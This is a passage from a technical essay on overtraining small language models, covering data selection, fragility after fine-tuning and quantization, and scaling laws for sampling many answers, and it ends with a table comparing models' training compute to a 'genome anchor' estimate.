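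Token count is still a poor explanation, since the 350M model gained less than a point from the same increase. A better comparison is between LFM2-VL-1.6B and LFM2.5-VL-1.6B, which can also read images. Liquid AI built them on the two generations of its 1.2B network and tested them side by side. They scored 24.9% and 29.6% on MMLU-Pro. This suggests that roughly 5 of the 25 points came with the new base model and the rest from what Liquid AI did afterwards, although training on images may have erased some of the base model's gain.

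Liquid AI's variants show how much later training can change a model's scores when the token count is held fixed. They all start from the same base model, according to the card for *LFM2.5-1.2B-Base*. The version that writes out its reasoning before answering scored 88.0% on the competition problems in MATH-500, against 63.2% for the ordinary assistant version, but the two were about equal on GPQA. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* attributes the result to fine-tuning on worked solutions, followed by reinforcement learning and repeated merging of specialised versions. The company has not disclosed its training data, as *Faster Reasoning at the Edge* notes, so its developers are best placed to judge how much each step added.

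LFM2.5-230M, released in June 2026, was trained with nearly the same compute as LFM2-350M (2.6 × 10²² FLOP against 2.3 × 10²²). The scaling law predicts a loss about 3% higher for the smaller model, but it scored higher on eight of the ten tests in Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-230M*. Its later training included learning from LFM2.5-350M's outputs, which were not available when LFM2-350M was trained.

### How Meta chose 4 trillion tokens

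In *MobileLLM-R1*, Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a small model needs more than 10 trillion tokens to learn to reason. They trained a 949-million-parameter model on 4.2 trillion tokens from public datasets that together hold about 1.8 trillion. They spent most of their effort deciding how much of each dataset to use.

The team first built small probe sets of mathematics, code and general knowledge. A classifier and then a language model picked the most useful texts, and the team removed near-duplicates until about 10,000 examples remained from each source. They then trained models from scratch on all the main datasets except one, leaving out a different one each time, and measured the loss on the probe sets. Leaving out FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, raised the loss most in all three subjects. Program code also helped with mathematics more than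 mathematical text helped with code.

To set the proportions, the team estimated each example's influence, meaning how much training on it would lower the loss on the probe sets. Datasets with more influence per token received a larger share of the training. In two short final rounds of 100 billion tokens each, they recalculated the influence scores with the current model and discarded the examples that no longer helped. By the second round most examples scored zero or less, and Zhao and colleagues concluded that the model had little left to learn from the data. This conclusion applies to models of this size and to the subjects in the probe sets.

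According to the published proportions, about 900 billion of the 4 trillion tokens in the main pre-training phases (22%) came from four mathematical datasets. If an ordinary corpus contained 2% mathematics, a model would have to train on about 45 trillion tokens of it to get the same amount.

A model learns a skill mainly from text that exercises it, so the simplest way to replace token count with data selection is to raise the share of such text instead of training for longer on a diluted mix. This works only for the skills the developer selects for, and a small network has limited room for them. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned their model on mathematics and code, it scored 40.4% on MMLU, compared with 45.6% when they used scientific reasoning instead.

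### Scores against token counts

Zhao and colleagues tested base models from several developers using the same procedure. The table lists six of them by token count, with scores in percent. The count for Qwen2.5-1.5B is correct only if Alibaba trained the model on its whole corpus.

| Base model | Parameters | Tokens | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH-500 | MBPP (short programs) | Eight common-sense tests | MMLU |
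|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B (Google) | 1.00 billion | 2 trillion | 2.4 | 0.6 | 9.4 | 57.3 | 26.1 |
| MobileLLM-R1-950M | 0.95 billion | 4.2 trillion | 61.6 | 26.8 | 39.2 | 58.6 | 47.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.24 billion | up to 9 trillion | 6.8 | 1.6 | 26.6 | 58.4 | 32.0 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.71 billion | 11 trillion | 31.8 | 11.6 | 35.4 | 62.9 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.54 billion | 18 trillion | 68.4 | 31.0 | 44.6 | 58.7 | 61.2 |
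| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.60 billion | 36 trillion | 60.9 | 29.8 | 39.0 | 55.3 | 52.4 |

The mathematics scores do not rise consistently with model size or token count. Llama 3.2 1B trained on about twice as many tokens as Meta's newer model and solved a ninth as many GSM8K problems. The common-sense average varies much less and mostly rises with the number of parameters. *Small Language Models* (2024), a survey of models with under 4 billion parameters, found only a weak correlation between token count and accuracy, especially beyond 1 trillion tokens. Such comparisons mix models trained on different data with different methods, so a weak correlation does not rule out that more tokens would improve a given model.

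Zhao and colleagues describe their model as matching or surpassing Qwen3-0.6B on several reasoning tests with 11.7% of its tokens. The base scores are close on mathematics, and Meta's model was well ahead on HumanEval, a coding test, at 46.3% against 30.5%. After fine-tuning, it led on three of five tests:

| Test | MobileLLM-R1-950M | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 74.0 | 73.0 |
| GSM8K | 67.5 | 79.2 |
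| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 15.5 | 11.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 16.3 | 17.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 19.9 | 14.9 |

Meta's model may be ahead because of better data, but it also has 59% more parameters. The refitted scaling law predicts a loss of about 2.23 for Meta's model and 2.27 for Qwen3-0.6B, so Meta's should be ahead even with ordinary text. Training it took less than a fifth of the compute used for Qwen3-0.6B. Qwen3-0.6B, though smaller, still had the higher MMLU score, perhaps because broad knowledge depends more on the amount and variety of text.

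Comparing Meta's model with SmolLM2 is a stronger test of data selection, because SmolLM2 had almost twice the parameters and more than twice the training tokens. The scaling law predicts that SmolLM2 should be clearly better, and it scored higher on common sense and MMLU, but Meta's model solved twice as many GSM8K problems. To rule out differences in later training as the cause, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned both models on the same reasoning examples. Meta's model then scored 57.8% on MATH-500, and SmolLM2 scored 41.4%.

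Some of that advantage may come from practice on similar questions. Zhao and colleagues kept the tests out of the procedure for choosing data, but about 1% of the tokens in their last mid-training round came from the training questions of GSM8K, ARC and other tests. These questions have the same form as the ones used for scoring but are not the same questions. They also used Llama 3.1 8B as a teacher in the final rounds, so part of the model's skill comes from a larger network.

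Hugging Face also adjusted SmolLM2's data mix by hand at each stage, based on how the model had performed after the previous one. It built new mathematics, code and conversation datasets where the existing ones were too small or poor in quality. Meta later used one of them, FineMath. Hugging Face reported that SmolLM2 outperformed Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, it beat Llama on all five measures in the table above but beat Qwen only on common sense.

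### What a token count measures

Token counts also don't show how much of the text is new. Zhao and colleagues drew about 605 billion tokens from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages that holds 12.6 billion, so the model was trained on each page about 48 times on average. It was trained on Wikipedia about 28 times and on FineWeb-Edu less than twice.

Repeated tokens take as much compute as new ones but teach the model less, and D in the scaling law stands for new tokens. Setting D to the full 4.2 trillion tokens therefore gives a predicted loss that is too low, and setting it to the 1.8 trillion distinct tokens probably gives one that is too high. The model's GSM8K score suggests that repeating a small amount of good text can still be worth the compute.

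Synthetic text also makes token counts harder to compare. A model can write only what it learned in training or found in the documents it was given, so a trillion tokens of its writing should contain less new information than a trillion tokens written by many people. But synthetic text may be easier to learn from, because a developer can ask for worked solutions or for textbook explanations, which are rare on the web. This can help a lot with mathematics even if the text adds few facts.

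By contrast, distillation, which Meta also used for Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, gives the model more information per token. For LFM2, Liquid AI gave the small model a 7-billion-parameter teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens at every position. Eleven trillion tokens of such training may be worth more than 11 trillion tokens of plain text.

Two models with the same size, the same token count and similar scores can also gain different amounts from later training. Zhao and colleagues pre-trained four copies of a model on about 1 trillion tokens each, changing only the learning rate. The copies scored between 26.9% and 27.9% on MMLU. After identical mid-training, the copy with the lowest learning rate still scored 27.6%, while the one with the highest scored 36.3%. The researchers call the study preliminary. They suspect that higher learning rates make the network use more of its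 parameters, which helps it gain more from later training.

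## OLMo-1B: when longer pre-training makes later training worse

Zhao and colleagues suggested that the learning rate in pre-training may affect how much a small model gains from later training. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that the length of pre-training can matter too. A model with about 1 billion parameters performed worse after fine-tuning if it had been pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens rather than 2.3 trillion. They called this catastrophic overtraining, after catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills while learning new ones.

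If the effect is general, some of the compute used to train small models on 10 to 36 trillion tokens made the finished models worse. Their token counts would then be a poor guide to how much data a network of that size can use.

### Six checkpoints of one model

The Allen Institute for AI has published checkpoints of its OLMo-1B model, which are copies saved at many points during pre-training. Springer and colleagues took six of them, pre-trained on 0.04 to 3.1 trillion tokens, and fine-tuned each in the same way. The main experiment used Anthropic-HH, a set of 180,000 instructions with answers. For each checkpoint they tried seven learning rates (the size of the adjustments in training) and kept the one that gave the best instruction-following. They measured this with AlpacaEval, in which Llama 3 70B compares a model's answers with those of a fixed reference model. They also ran ten standard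 tests of reasoning, knowledge and common sense to see what the model had kept from pre-training.

Before fine-tuning, OLMo-1B improved on every test with more pre-training. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval than the 2.3-trillion one, and about 2% lower on ARC, the school science test. It scored about the same as the 1.5-trillion checkpoint, so the second half of pre-training did not improve the fine-tuned model.

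A drop of 2% is modest, but so is the gain from the extra text. The refitted law from Besiroglu and colleagues predicts that going from 2.35 to 3.09 trillion tokens lowers the loss by 0.006, or about 0.3%. To cancel that gain, fine-tuning only has to damage the later checkpoint slightly more than the earlier one. Springer and colleagues put the turning point at about 2.5 trillion tokens, but they had no checkpoint between 2.35 and 3.09 trillion, so its position is uncertain.

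### Noise, and fine-tuning at small scale

The OLMo-1B checkpoints come from a single run in which the learning rate fell over time, so they differ in learning rate as well as token count. To separate the two effects, Springer and colleagues trained their own models of 15, 30 and 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero by the end of every run.

They first added random noise to the parameters and measured how much worse the model then predicted web text. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had trained, a pattern they call progressive sensitivity. As training continued, the error after adding noise fell while the model was improving faster than the damage grew, then rose once the damage grew faster. With more noise, the rise began after fewer training tokens.

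Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. A developer can reduce the damage with a lower learning rate, but the model may then learn the new task less well. When Springer and colleagues chose the best rate for each checkpoint, the outcome depended on the task:

| Model and fine-tuning data | Skill taught by fine-tuning | Abilities from pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B, instructions | Worse beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens | Worse on several tests |
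| OLMo-1B, questions about images | Kept improving | Worse on some tests |
| OLMo 7B, same procedures, up to 3 trillion tokens | No decline | No decline |
| 30 million parameters: school mathematics, program code or film reviews | No decline | Worse |
| 30 million parameters: whether one sentence implies another | Worse | Worse |
| 30 million parameters: sorting questions by type | Worse | No decline |
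| 30 million parameters: everyday social situations | No decline | No decline |

The 7B result does not show that larger models avoid this decline. Three trillion tokens is about 430 per parameter for a 7B model, while OLMo-1B had about 2,500 at its turning point. If the turning point depends on this ratio, a 7B model would reach it at around 17 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues left open whether it would then decline.

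### A linear model of the effect

Springer and colleagues also proved that the effect can occur in a very simple network, with two linear layers that learn to reproduce a fixed linear map. Such a network learns the map's components one at a time, strongest first. Learning a component of strength s lowers the pre-training loss by s². But each learned component also gives noise something to distort. If the noise has variance γ² and the map has d dimensions, learning one more component changes the loss after noise by at least

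2dγ² × s − s² = (2dγ² − s) × s

This is positive when s is below 2dγ². Components learned later in training are weaker, so beyond some point each new one makes the noisy network worse.

In the fine-tuning version, the new task needs the same components at different strengths. A component that the network never learned stays at zero. Fine-tuning moves a learned component from s to the strength t that the new task requires, which adds (t − s)² to the pre-training loss. Learning the component had reduced that loss by s², so if t is more than twice s, the loss ends up higher than if the network had never learned it. With s = 1 and t = 3, for example, learning the component lowers the loss by 1 and fine-tuning then raises it by 4.

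A penalty for moving away from the pre-trained state keeps the network closer to it. With a penalty of strength λ, the component does harm only when t exceeds (2 + λ) × s, but the network learns the new task less well. Springer and colleagues describe the decline as inevitable without such a penalty, but their proof requires the new task to rely heavily on components that were weak in pre-training. The proof does not predict how many tokens a real language model can be pre-trained on before the decline begins.

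### Token count or learning rate

Other researchers have since found signs of the same fragility. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) measures how far copies of a model diverge after slightly different fine-tuning. On two language tasks, copies of the final checkpoint of MultiBERT, an older type of language model, diverged more than copies of earlier checkpoints. Overfitting may explain this result, because MultiBERT had passed over its training text about 100 times. Longer pre-training also made billion-parameter text generators less stable.

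Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, also found more forgetting in later checkpoints, but they attribute it mainly to the falling learning rate. Developers usually lower the rate towards the end of training because this reduces the loss. A lower rate also lets the network settle where the loss is more sharply curved, so the same change in parameters raises the loss more. In the simplest theory, the curvature settles near 2/η, where η is the learning rate, so halving the rate doubles the curvature.

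Hugging Face's 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 allows a test because its developers held the learning rate constant for most of the run. Rofin and colleagues found that the model's sensitivity to noise stayed flat during that phase and rose steeply when the rate began to fall, as forgetting after fine-tuning also jumped. The constant phase lasted about 10 trillion tokens, according to *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025). That is more than 3,000 tokens per parameter, a higher ratio than OLMo-1B had at its turning point.

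This is strong evidence that token count alone does not cause the effect, though Rofin and colleagues say it is correlational. They worked mostly with models of 1 to 3 billion parameters and did not test the fine-tuned models on new examples of the task. The experiments by Springer and colleagues do not settle the matter either. The learning rate for all their small models fell gradually to zero over the whole run, so a longer run also had a longer decline.

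Long pre-training does not always make small models collapse. Qwen3-0.6B received about 60,000 tokens per parameter, more than 20 times the ratio at which OLMo-1B declined, and still became a working assistant. It might have been better with less pre-training, which could be tested by fine-tuning an earlier checkpoint in the same way. Alibaba also used distillation, which is very different from one round of training on Anthropic-HH.

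Roberts and colleagues tested this more directly in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, where they fine-tuned models of under 1 billion parameters. After fine-tuning, the best overtrained models still beat the best compute-optimal ones when each model could make several attempts at a question, although the best ratio of tokens to parameters was somewhat lower than before.

### Remedies

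Several groups have tried to make the pre-trained network less fragile. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses sharpness-aware minimisation. At each step, this method moves the parameters slightly in the direction that raises the loss, works out the correction there, and applies it to the original parameters. This steers training towards parameter values where small changes do little harm, but each step takes about twice as much computation.

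In 60-million-parameter models trained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on program code raised the loss on web text by 0.1 with this method and by 0.5 without it, for the same performance on code. The method's advantage grew with the number of pre-training tokens. A higher learning rate also helped, as did lowering the rate over only the last 5% of training. Watts and colleagues got the lowest pre-training loss by lowering it over the last 20%, so the schedule that produces the best base model may not produce the best fine-tuned one.

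The method also worked on a larger model. Watts and colleagues took OLMo-2-1B, which had trained on 4 trillion tokens, and continued with sharpness-aware training for 50 billion more, only about 1% of the original run. After fine-tuning on mathematics, it had forgotten 31% less than a copy that received 50 billion tokens of standard training instead.

Other remedies change the fine-tuning. Rofin and colleagues found that a lower fine-tuning rate preserved more of the model's abilities at the same training loss on the new task. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), Kotha and Liang reduced forgetting by mixing pre-training text into the fine-tuning data. In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026), Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues repeated the experiment on overtrained models and found that either mixing in pre-training text or shifting gradually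 from the old objective to the new one reduced the damage. At least part of the harm therefore comes from switching abruptly from pre-training to fine-tuning.

### Storing parameters in fewer bits

Developers often shrink a finished model by rounding its parameters, typically from 16 bits each to 8 or 4, which is called quantization. Rounding changes every parameter slightly, much as noise does, so a fragile model should lose more from it. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, had already found this before Springer and colleagues studied fine-tuning. They trained models of 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, rounded them to various precisions, and fitted the extra loss with

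extra loss = c × (D^g / P^h) × e^(−b/k)

where b is the number of bits per parameter and c, g, h and k are fitted constants. The exponents g and h came out similar, so the extra loss depends mainly on tokens per parameter. It also grows exponentially as the number of bits falls.

Extra text therefore raises this loss while it shrinks the data penalty, B/D^β. With K for everything in the rounding formula except D^g, the total loss after rounding is lowest at

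D = (β × B / (g × K))^(1/(β + g))

Beyond that number of tokens, more text makes the rounded model worse. The limit comes sooner with fewer bits, which raise K, and later with a larger model, which lowers K. Kumar and colleagues saw the loss after rounding rise with extra text in some of their most overtrained models. Ouyang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024). They suggest that the parameters of a fully trained model barely move late in training, so rounding pushes them outside the range in which the model has been working.

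Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also dispute the role of token count here. They rounded the weights of hundreds of checkpoints from six families of open models, with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. In SmolLM3, the damage from 4-bit rounding stayed roughly level while the learning rate was constant, then rose sharply as the rate fell. They also trained a 160-million-parameter model on up to 100 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate at several points, and the damage afterwards was about the same each time.

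When they repeated Kumar and colleagues' experiment with a learning rate that stayed constant and then declined, the damage no longer grew with token count at 160 million parameters, and it grew more slowly at 70 million. Token count may therefore matter a little for the smallest networks, which are also the most overtrained at a given number of tokens. The remedies also overlap. The sharpness-aware stage that Watts and colleagues added to OLMo-2-1B cut the damage from 4-bit rounding by 40%, and Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues reduced it by averaging the parameters of several versions of a model.

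Sensitivity to rounding weakens the economic case for overtraining, which is that a small model is cheaper to run. Rounding the parameters saves memory, and it also saves time because the speed of text generation depends largely on how fast the hardware can read them from memory. By the refitted law, a model of 750 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens matches a compute-optimal model of 4.4 billion. At 16 bits per parameter, the small model takes 1.5 gigabytes and the large one 8.8, almost six times as much. If the small model can be rounded only to 8 bits and the large one to 4, they take 0.75 and 2.2 gigabytes, which cuts the small model's advantage in half.

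Rounding can also cancel the gain from extra training text. The same law predicts that going from 1.5 to 36 trillion tokens lowers the loss of the 750-million-parameter model by only 0.05. If rounding raises the longer-trained model's loss by 0.05 more than the shorter-trained model's, the two models have the same loss in use, even though the longer-trained one took 24 times as much compute to train.

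## Overtraining when a model answers by sampling many times

A developer can often get better answers from a finished model by having it answer the same question many times and keeping one. The model draws each token at random from its predicted probabilities, so the answers differ. If each answer has a 10% chance of being right, 30 answers have a 96% chance of including a right one. For the same compute, a small model can write many more answers than a large one. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts and colleagues concluded that a developer who plans to sample this way should train a much smaller model than the 20-to-1 rule suggests, on far more tokens per parameter.

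### Two compute limits

The developer chooses the number of parameters, P, the number of training tokens, D, and the number of answers per question, k, within two limits:

6 × P × D ≤ C_train

2 × P × k ≤ C_inf

C_train is the compute available for training, and C_inf is the compute available for each token of the answer when the model is used. Adding one token to each of k answers takes 2 × P × k operations. Within these limits, Roberts and colleagues look for the lowest loss or, in a second version, the highest accuracy over k answers.

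More training text and more answers both help, so the developer uses all the training and inference compute allowed. The model's size P then determines the amount of training text, D = C_train/(6P), and the number of answers, k = C_inf/(2P). Halving the size doubles both but makes the network weaker.

The paper's introduction describes a single budget for training and use, but these equations treat the two separately, so a developer cannot use them to decide whether to move compute from one to the other. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) studies a shared budget for a simple linear model. At the best split, a little more compute helps equally in training and in use, and training gets a larger share while it is still making extra attempts more effective. In another simplified model, *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds that extra attempts help more than extra training when the task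 is easy enough and the system that scores the answers is good. Neither result gives a ratio that a developer could apply to a real language model.

### From training loss to accuracy over k answers

Let p be the probability that a single answer to a given question is right. The loss on that question is −ln p. The probability that at least one of k independent answers is right, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Roberts and colleagues connect pass@k to the scaling law in two ways.

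Their loss model replaces −ln p with −ln(pass@k), averages it over the questions, and adds a term to Hoffmann's formula:

L = E + A/P^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

The term G/k^γ is the extra loss from having only k attempts, where G and γ are fitted constants. With one attempt per question, the term equals G, and the formula reduces to the ordinary scaling law.

Their accuracy model takes more steps:

1. They fit Hoffmann's law to the loss on the test questions, which gives a predicted loss for any P and D.
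2. A fitted S-shaped curve converts that loss into the average accuracy of a single answer, μ.
3. The predicted loss also gives a second number, ν, for how closely the questions cluster around that average. Together, μ and ν define a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, which describes how p varies across questions.
4. Averaging pass@k over this distribution gives the accuracy over k answers, 1 − Beta(a, b + k)/Beta(a, b), where a = μν, b = (1 − μ)ν and Beta is the standard beta function.

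The third step matters because questions differ in difficulty. If a model has a 20% chance of answering each question correctly in one half of a test and no chance on the other half, its average accuracy is 10%. Putting 10% into the pass@k formula predicts success on 94% of questions after 27 attempts. The true figure is 50%, because extra attempts don't help on questions the model can never answer.

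### Why sampling favours a smaller model

The loss model shows where the optimum lies. The condition for a compute-optimal model gains one term, because a larger model also leaves room for fewer answers:

α × A/P^α = β × B/D^β + γ × G/k^γ

The extra term makes a larger model more costly, so the best size is smaller.

Sardana and colleagues' older argument for overtraining assumed that a model would answer each question once and that heavy use would offset the extra training compute. The newer argument does not depend on how many questions the model will answer, because even on a single question, a large model can make fewer attempts than a small one with the same compute.

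If C_inf stays fixed while the training budget grows, the data penalty shrinks towards zero but the sampling penalty does not. The best model size therefore levels off, and nearly all further training compute goes into more tokens, which pushes the recommended number of tokens per parameter far above 20 at large budgets.

Raising C_inf has the opposite effect in this formula, because it shrinks the sampling penalty and makes a larger, less overtrained model best. With unlimited attempts, the optimum returns to the ordinary one. So planning to draw more answers is not by itself a reason to overtrain more. Roberts and colleagues plot the best ratios without listing their values, and describe them as fairly stable across inference budgets.

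The formula also implies that, for a model of fixed size, extra training text lowers the loss by the same amount however many answers the model samples. Sampling many answers is mainly a reason to choose a smaller model. It gives little reason to train a model on more tokens if the genome anchor has already fixed its size at 750 million parameters.

### What the experiment found

Roberts and colleagues fitted both models to 106 training runs of language models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, using about 50 million to 120 billion tokens of web text. 85 of the runs came from an earlier scaling study, and the team did the other 21 to cover higher ratios of tokens to parameters. They tested the language models on four public datasets and four sets of 1,000 simple questions written by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

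For their direct comparison, they set C_train at 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and C_inf at 2 × 10⁹ FLOP per token. The two limits give these choices for five of the model sizes in the study:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Answers per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 million | 115 billion | 3,100 | 27 |
| 84 million | 51 billion | 600 | 12 |
| 149 million | 29 billion | 190 | 7 |
| 455 million | 9.4 billion | 21 | 2 |
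| 901 million | 4.7 billion | 5 | 1 |

Every row has the same training compute and about the same inference compute. The 455-million-parameter model is almost exactly the size the 20-to-1 rule recommends. The next table compares the best overtrained model on each task with the model the team labelled Chinchilla-optimal. Scores are pass@k in percent, with model sizes in brackets.

| Task | Best overtrained model | Chinchilla-optimal model |
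|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 49.9 (37M) | 27.3 (455M) |
| OpenBookQA (science and general knowledge) | 1.4 (37M) | 0.3 (901M) |
| SciQ (science exams) | 1.2 (37M) | 0.22 (611M) |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.14 (149M) | 0.07 (611M) |
| Simple facts | 14.6 (84M) | 5.8 (901M) |
| Arithmetic in steps | 57.9 (37M) | 18.4 (901M) |
| Common-sense causes | 8.1 (37M) | 1.4 (901M) |
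| Spatial reasoning | 6.0 (37M) | 1.1 (901M) |

The overtrained model scored higher in every comparison. The fairest was on LAMBADA, where a model trained at the usual ratio of tokens to parameters had two attempts and scored 23 points lower. On five other tasks, the comparison model had 901 million parameters, only about 5 training tokens per parameter, and a single attempt. On OpenBookQA, the overtrained model had about 24 times as many attempts but scored less than five times as high.

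Some scores are far below the 25% that guessing would give on a four-choice test because the team measured the probability that the model would write the text of the correct answer. A score of 1.4% after 27 attempts still has little practical use.

The advantage also survived fine-tuning, though it was proportionally much smaller than before. When the team fine-tuned models on SciQ and counted only errors in the answers, an 84-million-parameter model scored 66.8% and the best ordinary model, with 347 million parameters, scored 57.6%.

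To test extrapolation, the team fitted both formulas to the 85 earlier runs alone and predicted the results of the new, overtrained ones. The loss formula was off by 2.8% and the accuracy formula by 8.4%. Both predicted better results than the overtrained models achieved. Sardana and colleagues found an error in the same direction when they extrapolated from short runs.

### Choosing among the answers

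Pass@k counts a question as solved if any of the k sampled answers is right, even if nobody could tell which one. Roberts and colleagues did not have to pick out the right answer, because they calculated each score from the probability of the known correct answer. A developer whose users ask questions with unknown answers needs another way to choose among the samples.

According to *Predicting Inference-Time Scaling Gains from Labeled Validation-Set Output Statistics* (2026), the usual ways to choose among sampled answers are a verifier that scores each one and a vote that picks the most common one. Voting can lose most of the benefit of sampling many times. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) approximates a successful vote as at least some fixed number of correct answers. If a model has a 10% chance of being right on each attempt and needs five correct answers to win the vote, 27 attempts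 succeed about 13% of the time, compared with 94% under pass@k, which requires only one correct answer. If a wrong answer is more common than the right one, more votes will usually make the result worse.

A verifier works best when checking is reliable and takes little compute, as with program code that must pass tests. The UK's AI Security Institute found that extra compute helped frontier AI agents most where they could check their own work and did little where feedback was missing or delayed, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. Roberts told VentureBeat, in *Train-to-Test scaling explained*, that the method suits coding and that he expected less benefit for knowledge-heavy uses such as chat. Yet none of the eight tasks involved writing code, and several mainly tested recall. The budget also leaves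 out the compute that a verifier would use.

Longer training can make sampling less useful, because a model that becomes very confident in one answer will keep repeating it. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* reports that longer fine-tuning with the standard loss reduced accuracy over many attempts. Someone raised this possibility with Roberts at a talk in August, published as Snorkel AI's *Train-to-Test (T²) Scaling Laws* (2026). He replied that his team had used the same fine-tuning for every model and had not modelled how much compute to spend on it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) addresses part of that question by using chess to study how to divide compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning.

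Sampling independent short answers is only one way to use extra computation. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, writes that developers mainly use long chains of reasoning, which models learn to produce through reinforcement learning. The pass@k formula does not describe these chains, because each step can build on the one before.

### From 901 million parameters to real models

The forecasts extend to 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, about 400,000 times the largest budget in the study. At the talk, Roberts pointed to Liquid AI's LFM2.5-350M, which has 80,000 training tokens per parameter, as a real model close to the forecast. Training it took about 2,300 times as much compute as the largest runs in the study. Liquid AI's choice was similar to the recommended one, but that doesn't show it was the best use of the company's compute.

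Heavy overtraining was already normal at this size. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) collected parameter and token counts for 257 base models and found a median of about 6,800 tokens per parameter for dense models below 1 billion parameters. The median was 1,040 for those with 1 to 10 billion parameters and 210 for those with 10 to 100 billion. These ratios are easy to confuse with multiples of the 20-to-1 rule. The appendix by Roberts and colleagues describes Llama 2 7B as trained at about 290 times the recommended ratio, but 290 is its number of tokens per parameter, about 14 times the rule.

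Small models may also be unable to do some tasks, however many attempts they get. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills that small ones* describes an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic, Stanford and elsewhere trained models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text with two artificial tasks mixed in. Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks reliably. The researchers' explanation is that a small network briefly learns from a rare example, then loses most of what it learned while training on common ones. If p is close to zero for such a task, 27 attempts, or even 200, will rarely help.

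The supply of text also limits overtraining. The formulas treat every training token as new, and Roberts acknowledged to VentureBeat that a developer who took the recommendation to the extreme might run out of data. When a developer can only repeat the same text, the advice can reverse. Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026) find in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* that the best model size then keeps growing with compute. For 5 trillion tokens and 10²⁹ FLOP, they extrapolate to about 7,000 times as many parameters as the 20-to-1 rule gives, spread over several models whose predictions the developer combines. Their formula minimises loss and leaves out the compute needed to run the models.

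## Actual training compute of small models against the genome anchor's figure

The table lists the main overtrained models and experiments in order of training compute, calculated with C ≈ 6 × P × D. The last column gives the ratio of the genome anchor's median, 3 × 10³³ FLOP, to each model's compute.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | Anchor's median divided by this |
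|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roberts and colleagues, most overtrained of the compared models | 37 million | 115 billion | 3,100 | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Sardana and colleagues, longest run of the smallest model | 151 million | 1.5 trillion | 10,000 | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 2.2 × 10¹² |
| Sardana and colleagues, longest run at the anchor's size | 749 million | 375 billion | 500 | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 1.8 × 10¹² |
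| OLMo-1B | about 1 billion | 3.1 trillion | 3,100 | 1.9 × 10²² | 1.6 × 10¹¹ |
| MobileLLM-R1-950M | 949 million | 4.2 trillion | 4,400 | 2.4 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10¹¹ |
| LFM2.5-230M | 230 million | 19 trillion | 83,000 | 2.6 × 10²² | 1.1 × 10¹¹ |
| LFM2-700M | 700 million | 11 trillion | 16,000 | 4.6 × 10²² | 6.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 490 million | 18 trillion | 37,000 | 5.3 × 10²² | 5.7 × 10¹⁰ |
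| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.23 billion | up to 9 trillion | up to 7,300 | up to 6.6 × 10²² | 4.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 600 million | 36 trillion | 60,000 | 1.3 × 10²³ | 2.3 × 10¹⁰ |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 4.2 × 10⁹ |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 4,500 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10⁹ |

Even Qwen3-8B, which has more than ten times the anchor's parameters, was trained with 1.7 billion times less compute than the anchor's median estimate. But the training runs for these small models are large by the standards of 2020. Cotra put the most compute-intensive run of 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar, at about 10²³ FLOP. She gave almost no probability to transformative AI needing less than that, because if it did, some company would probably have built it already. Alibaba has since used slightly more compute than AlphaStar to train a model with 600 million parameters.

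Developers of the commercial models chose each model's size based on the cost of running it or the device it had to fit on, then trained it on most or all of the text they had already collected. Meta's MobileLLM-R1 is an exception, because its team set the token budget by choosing text carefully and repeated some of that text many times. In the research runs, the number of tokens was the variable under study.

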